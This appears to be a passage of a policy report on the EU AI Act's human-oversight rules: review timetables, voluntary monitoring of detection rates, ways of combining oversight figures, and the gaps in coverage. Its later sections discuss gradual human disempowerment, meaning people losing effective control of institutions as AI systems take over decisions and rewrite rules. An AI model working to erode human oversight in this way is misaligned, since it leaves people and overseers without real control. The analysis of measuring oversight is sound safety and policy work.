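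The guidance can't require providers to report any of this. Under the original Act, the Commission had to set the template in a binding implementing act, but the 2026 amendment replaced that with guidance. The amendment's recitals describe the template as voluntary, so that providers can fit monitoring to their organisation. A provider still needs a monitoring plan but can leave the detection rate out of it. Article 72 also excludes sensitive operational data held by police, so a provider of face recognition may never learn how often the two reviewers of a match were wrong.

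### What Article 112 puts under review

Article 112, which the 2026 amendment didn't change, requires the Commission to review the Act at fixed intervals. The table follows the text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

| Paragraph | When | Task | Are the oversight duties covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | Assess whether to change the list of high-risk uses or the list of banned practices | No, only which systems they apply to |
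| 2 | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Evaluate Annex III's areas, the systems with extra transparency duties, and supervision and governance | No |
| 3 | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Report on the whole Act, with a proposal to amend it where appropriate | Yes |
| 4 | In the reports under paragraph 2 | Look at authorities' resources, penalties, standards and common specifications, and new companies | Indirectly, through standards |
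| 5 | By 2 August 2028 | Evaluate the AI Office and its powers | No |
| 6 | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Review standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | No |
| 7 | By 2 August 2028, then every three years | Evaluate voluntary codes that apply high-risk requirements to other systems | Only as voluntary commitments |
| 8 and 9 | During each review | Gather information from authorities and consider other institutions' views | As a source of evidence |
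| 10 | Whenever necessary | Propose amendments, in light of technology and effects on people | Yes |
| 11 | No date | Develop a method for evaluating risk levels (AI Office) | No |
| 12 | With any relevant amendment | Respect the rules of sectors such as aviation and machinery | As a constraint |
| 13 | By 2 August 2031 | Assess how the Act has been enforced | Only their enforcement |

Paragraph 3 is the only scheduled review that clearly includes Article 14. "Supervision and governance" in paragraph 2 refers to public authorities, not the people who oversee a credit tool. But the 2028 report must cover the harmonised standards, so it could discuss whether a standard on human oversight should include a detection rate.

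The method for evaluating "risk levels" in paragraph 11 is meant to decide which systems belong on the Act's lists, not how much risk is tolerable. The Commission applied it in the first yearly review by consulting member states, holding a public consultation that received 547 responses, and sorting 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. About 30% of the incidents deserved a closer look, and roughly a third of those probably fell within the areas of Annex III.

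The Commission then asked whether each new use was at least as risky as the uses already on the list. This comparison ranks uses by risk but does not establish how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. The incident data would not help much to set that limit either, because the database contains brief summaries, mostly based on media reports. The Commission avoided giving precise proportions for that reason. The summaries are also unlikely to record whether a human reviewer had a chance to catch the error.

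### Reviews that come too early

The first four-yearly reviews are due on 2 August 2028, the day the rules for products under Annex I begin to apply and eight months after the rules for Annex III systems do.

In practice, the Commission will have less than eight months of evidence, because reports take time to write. Its consultation for the first yearly review closed on 18 July 2025, and the report came out ten months later, on 20 May 2026. If the 2028 report takes as long, its consultation will close in early October 2027, two months before any bank has to comply. The Commission had the same problem with the first yearly review, in which it said practical experience with the high-risk rules would make them easier to evaluate.

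The full review of August 2029 will be better informed, but with the same delay it would draw on only ten months of experience with Annex III systems and two with Annex I products. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply, so the first full review to include those systems would be the one due in 2033.

A target can go out of date faster than that. Suppose a bank starts in December 2027 with a tool that gets 4% of scores wrong and officers who wrongly change 0.5% of the correct scores. If the tool's errors halve every year, an 87% target starts to do more harm than good in the autumn of 2030. If the Commission proposed a correction with its August 2029 report, and the other institutions acted as quickly as they did in 2026, the correction would enter into force in April 2030, about half a year before the target becomes harmful. Any transition period for companies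 could easily take up that time.

The Commission doesn't have to wait for these dates. Paragraph 10 lets it propose an amendment whenever one is necessary, and it proposed the 2026 amendment six months before it published its first yearly review.

### The 2026 amendment as a test case

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply. That deadline probably explains much of the speed. A proposal to correct an outdated detection rate would have no such deadline and could take far longer.

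The law firm William Fry writes in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* that the substantive high-risk obligations "have not moved in any material respect". The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed their reach. The duties start later, so more systems can reach the market before then and stay exempt until their design changes. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that an AI system used only for convenience or to optimise performance doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 2(13) may narrow the duties further. Lawmakers can therefore reduce the number of people whom oversight protects without changing the standard that oversight must meet.

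They also made some rules stricter. The yearly review had found that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amendment, which was already under negotiation, bans such systems from 2 December 2026. It shows that lawmakers can tighten the Act quickly when a harm is vivid and widely condemned, but a fall in a detection rate from 87% to 66% is unlikely to cause the same outcry.

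Parliament and the Council also declined to give the Commission control over timing. Under the original proposal, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law sets that date as the start. Lawmakers may have chosen a fixed date only because it is easier for companies to plan around, but if they wouldn't let the Commission choose a starting date, they might also hesitate to let it decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable.

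### Keeping revision from becoming a way to lower the level

A target that is easy to revise can keep up with technology, but it is also easier to lower under pressure. The recitals of the 2026 amendment cite a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and lenders could make the same complaint about reviewing files. Suppose guidelines recommend a detection rate of 87%. After such complaints, the Commission cuts it to 75% without a vote in Parliament or the Council, and describes the change as an update for better tools. If a bank's tool still gets 4% of scores wrong, its wrong results rise from 100 to 148 per 10,000 applicants.

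Putting the target figure in the Act would prevent anyone from lowering it quietly, since the Parliament and the Council would have to vote for the change in public. But it would also prevent a justified reduction for banks with much better tools. Raising the figure would be just as hard, for instance if a tool started making decisions with more serious consequences.

A reasonable compromise is to put the purpose of review and the detection rate in different texts. A common specification, or the Act itself, could fix the purpose, including the tolerated share of wrong results. Guidelines could then explain how to calculate the detection rate for a given tool, with examples that the Commission updates every year. The Commission could change these examples quickly, but it would need approval from the member states' committee, or from Parliament and the Council, to raise the tolerated share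 of wrong results.

The Act already contains a safeguard of this kind. Under both Article 7 and Article 2(13), the Commission may relax the rules only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Applied to oversight with a 1% limit on wrong results, the same condition would let a bank lower its target to 66% if its tool now got only 0.5% of scores wrong and its officers, now more cautious, wrongly changed just 0.05% of the right ones. That would leave 0.22% of results wrong. A bank whose officers had simply got worse and now let 1.8% through could not lower its target. The condition can be applied only if someone measures those shares, and the monitoring template due in September 2027 is the natural place to ask for them, even if providers are free to leave the answers blank.

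## What the figures would show about human control

If every bank, employer and public office measured how well its overseers do their job, a combined figure for a sector or a country might show whether people are keeping or slowly losing control over decisions that software helps to make. The Act will generate plenty of data once its rules start to apply to credit and hiring tools in December 2027, but very little of it will be about overseers' performance. A combined figure would also leave out many decisions that people would expect it to include.

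### The data the Act will generate

| Source | Who supplies it | Who can see it | Anything about oversight performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database: systems | Providers | The public, apart from police, migration and border entries | Only if the instructions for use mention it |
| EU database: deployments | Public authorities | The same | Only if the impact assessment summary mentions it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, users of credit and some insurance tools | Market surveillance authorities | A description of oversight, with no figures required |
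| Serious-incident reports | Providers | National authorities and the Commission | No, only harm that has already happened |
| Logs | Deployers and providers | Authorities, on request | Overrides and review times, if the system records them |

Only the database will be open to the public. *Article 71* requires its entries to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download them all. The fields listed in *Annex VIII* include the system's purpose, the data it uses and the countries where it is on sale. No field covers how often overseers catch errors. However, providers must upload their instructions for use, except for police, migration and border systems, so any detection rate stated there would become public.

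The database will show even less about how systems are used. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on registration, deployers register only if they are public authorities or EU bodies, or act on behalf of one. The database will therefore list a welfare office but not a bank, and readers won't be able to tell from it whether a credit tool scores a thousand people a year or ten million. Police entries go into a restricted section, which under *Article 49* leaves out the summary of the impact assessment.

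The full impact assessments contain more, but they may repeat each other. In similar cases, Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A hundred banks that use the same tool could therefore file much the same paragraph about oversight. Deployers must update an assessment when something in it changes, but they don't have to update it at fixed intervals, so the assessments won't form a regular series.

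Incident reports are the closest thing Europe has to a count of failures. The European Commission's *Article 73* text gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone died, and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. National authorities pass every report on to the Commission. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as early warning of harmful patterns.

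An incident is serious only if it leads to a harm on the Act's list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page explains. The list includes death, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An error that a loan officer corrects in time never becomes an incident, so the reports can't show what share of errors officers catch. A low count could mean that officers stopped nearly all the harm or that nobody noticed the harm.

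Logs and test results stay with the companies until an authority asks for them. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. That documentation probably includes the results of a seeded test that a bank ran to comply. An equality body could then combine results from across the sector, though only from banks that had run a test.

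### Adding up detection rates

Even with complete data, the total depends on how someone adds it up. In this invented example, three deployers use tools that all get 4% of outputs wrong. The last column gives a rough weight for the harm an uncorrected error does.

| Deployer | Decisions a year | Wrong outputs | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank offering small overdrafts | 90,000 | 3,600 | 90% | 3,240 | 1 |
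| Mortgage lender | 9,000 | 360 | 40% | 144 | 50 |
| Welfare office | 1,000 | 40 | 80% | 32 | 50 |

The detection rate is 70% when averaged by system, so that each deployer counts equally. It is 85% when averaged by decision, because overseers corrected 3,416 of the 4,000 errors. It is 51% when weighted by stakes, because they prevented 12,040 of 23,600 points of harm.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 70% is the figure for a typical deployer, the 85% is the chance that someone corrects a randomly chosen error, and the 51% is the share of harm that oversight prevents. A minister could quote the 85% and truthfully say that people correct most mistakes, even though most mortgage applicants with a wrong score never have it corrected.

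The average by stakes seems closest to the Act's aim of reducing risk, but it is also the easiest to dispute, because the Act does not specify how much weight a wrong overdraft decision should have relative to a wrong mortgage decision. If a wrong benefit decision counted for 500 points instead of 50, because it can leave someone with no income, the result would rise from 51% to 64%.

An average can also rise when the detection rate falls at every deployer. Suppose the bank doubles its overdraft business while the rate falls by one percentage point at all three deployers. The average by decision rises from 85.4% to 86.6%, because the bank has the best rate and now accounts for more of the decisions. Statisticians avoid this problem in price indices by holding the weights fixed for a few years, and the same method would show the one-point fall here. But fixed weights go out of date, and they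 leave out any use of AI that began after they were chosen.

It may be better to publish error counts for each type of decision. The three deployers left 584 errors uncorrected, of which 360 concerned overdrafts, 216 mortgages and eight benefits. Listing these numbers separately avoids the need for weights and lets readers judge how serious the errors are. The counts should also include correct results that overseers changed to wrong ones.

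Counts and averages don't show whether the same people are affected each time. If ten banks use ten different tools, and each bank wrongly refuses ten applicants, the total is 100 wrongful refusals, and most of those applicants can get a loan elsewhere. If all ten banks use the same tool, they may refuse the same ten applicants. The total would still be 100, but those ten people couldn't borrow from any of the banks.

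Combining detection rates from different banks also requires a common test, because one bank's errors may be easier to spot than another's.

### Decisions the total would miss

The first gap comes from Article 6(3), which takes some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's text lists four kinds: systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect deviations from earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that translates foreign certificates for a recruiter, for example, does preparatory work. If it mistranslates a qualification, the recruiter may reject a good applicant, and no detection rate will include the mistake, because the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee the tool.

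Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, though authorities can ask for their reasoning. They must still register an exempt system, but the 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale from the registration form. Readers of the register will be able to count exempt systems but not see how widely they are used.

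The exemption may be narrow. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) concludes that the Commission's draft guidelines call for a strict reading of all four conditions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the guidelines also rule out the exemption for parts of a larger system, such as an AI agent, if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. So a provider couldn't avoid the duties by splitting a hiring agent into separate "preparatory" tools.

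The gap under Article 111, which exempts older models until their design changes significantly, could be larger. Providers may keep selling new units of these models, so the number of exempt systems can grow after December 2027. Providers that want to avoid the duties also have a reason not to change old designs significantly.

This could badly distort a total. Suppose new credit tools handle a fifth of a country's loan decisions and their overseers catch 87% of errors, while an older tool handles the rest and its overseers catch 40%. If both kinds of tool are wrong equally often, the true rate is about 49%, but the published rate is 87% because it covers only the new tools. When the older tool gets a new design and enters the figures, the published rate drops to 49%, although nobody's reviewing has changed. Anyone who publishes such a total should also publish the share of decisions it covers.

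Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give 31 December 2030 as the deadline for AI in certain large EU databases. The exemption from the two-person rule for police and border authorities could remove further checks from the count.

Most uses of AI are not in the high-risk class. Choosing who sees a bank's loan offers, drafting a ministry's briefing papers or picking the stories in a news feed does not by itself make a tool high-risk under the Act. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to oversee such tools, yet they may do more to shape what people want and what governments consider than credit scores do.

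Some decisions also stop reaching a person. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but not that someone look at each output. A bank could let its tool grant most loans automatically and have one officer watch a dashboard. If the tool is good, few results will be wrong and the bank may meet any sensible target. The figures would then show that applicants get accurate decisions, which matters a great deal, but not that people make fewer of those decisions. To show that, the bank would have to report the share of decisions that a person considers before they take effect, which none of the Act's data sources requires.

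### The argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, examines how humans could lose influence through many small steps. They argue that people influence institutions both through explicit control, such as voting or giving orders, and because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even when nobody forces it to.

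AI could weaken both. As AI systems take over work and judgement, institutions need people less and have less incentive to serve them. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its analysts saves money, and a rival that doesn't loses business. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this requires only that people and organisations follow their local incentives, not a sudden breakthrough or a hostile act by an AI. They think the result could be an existential catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses its influence over its future.

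*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The chain of events also depends on how institutions respond. Courts, unions and voters can block a step that looks profitable, and lawmakers can attach conditions to it, as they did in the AI Act. So the argument describes a risk but doesn't establish that human control will decline. It is still a good test for oversight figures, because an indicator of human control should change if that control is falling.

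Full compliance with Article 14 would mostly fail that test. Imagine a bank whose loan officers review every score in 2028. In 2030, the bank lets the scoring tool approve small loans by itself. In 2032, it stops training new underwriters, because officers can catch misread payslips without that training. In 2034, it lets software adjust the lending criteria every week, and a manager signs off on the changes. At each stage, the officers are competent for their task, the stop button works and the detection rate is 90%.

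The rate stays high because it measures errors against the bank's own rules. When software rewrites those rules, an output that follows them counts as correct, even if people at the bank would have wanted something different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general danger as formal authority persisting after effective influence has disappeared. The manager who signs off on the weekly changes has formal authority but perhaps very little effective influence.

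Some oversight measures would detect part of the decline. If officers lose skill, a fixed panel that judges the same kinds of case every year should reveal it. A stop drill could reveal more. Suppose the bank switches off its tool and can't process a single application for two weeks. The stop function passes the test because the system reached a safe state, but the bank has learned that stopping the tool causes more disruption than it can tolerate. Recording how long an organisation can work without its system, and at what capacity, would make the drill a rough indicator of dependence.

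Lawmakers wrote Article 14 to make individual products safer, and the bank's applicants may be better off in 2034 than they were in 2028, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the article. But the bank's 90% is not evidence that people still run the bank.

### A legal minimum and a historical baseline

Tracking human control over time requires a point of comparison, usually a historical baseline such as the situation in 2027. This baseline is easy to understand and, if the data exist, shows the direction of change.

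Nobody decided that the amount of control people had in 2027 was the right amount. Before AI, some loan officers discriminated and some benefit claims sat unread for months, so a fall from the 2027 level isn't always a loss. The choice of year is also arbitrary, and there is little data on detection rates because few organisations have measured them.

Baselines also tend to move. Suppose a person considers every refusal at first, and that share then falls by a tenth every year. Each drop looks modest compared with the previous year, but after ten years people consider only 35% of refusals. If the law had required a person to consider at least half, the figure after seven years, 48%, would have been a breach.

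The strongest argument that legal duties matter to gradual disempowerment is that a legal minimum doesn't change whenever practice does. Elected representatives debated it in public, it applies in every member state, and falling below it has consequences. An agreed minimum is valuable when each step towards less human control looks acceptable to the people taking it.

For now, the reply is stronger in principle than in practice. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and no minimum share of decisions that people must consider, so its only fixed standard is the word "effectively". Lawmakers can also change the rules, as they did in 2026 when they narrowed which safety components count as high-risk. In addition, a minimum doesn't show changes that occur above it. If a sector's detection rate fell from 95% to a required minimum of 87%, compliance would stay at 100%. Tracking therefore needs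 both the baseline, to show the decline, and the minimum, to show when it has gone too far.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties but lets member states go beyond its requirement that public bodies deploying AI assess the impact on rights. If that is right, a country could require its welfare offices to include detection rates in their assessments without waiting for the EU to act. One country's figures would be better than none, though they would be hard to compare with those of countries that asked for less.

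### Published proposals for indicators

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go undetected until people have already given up authority. It lists three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: telling helpful AI assistance apart from displacement, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and measuring which remedies work. It suggests following the same institutions over time, but says gradual loss of influence first needs a formal definition.

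*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes observable signs that institutions are losing capacity. Its model assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, which would halve it in a little over eight years, or about two of the Act's four-year review cycles. That assumption is shaky, because the paper also cites a study that measured skill losses of 10–15% a month under reliance on AI, and a loss of 10% a month would remove about 72% in a year. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15% a year, which give halving times between about 23 years and four years.

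Other work measures something different. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models. It connects these signs to the larger scenario by suggesting that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence). It acknowledges that any score rests on value judgements about which forms of influence matter, and that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed. A society in which a few executives controlled every AI system might therefore score well.

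None of these proposals takes its indicators from legal duties, and no clear example of one that does has emerged. The Act offers some of the material for such indicators. For each area of Annex III, an authority could publish the share of decisions made with systems that fall under the oversight duties, the share of those decisions that a person considers before they take effect, and the share of correct overrides that managers let stand. The first would show how far the duties reach, and the other two would show whether people still use the authority the law gives them. Even a complete set would cover only the listed areas, such as lending, hiring and policing, and would leave out much of the economy and culture that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.
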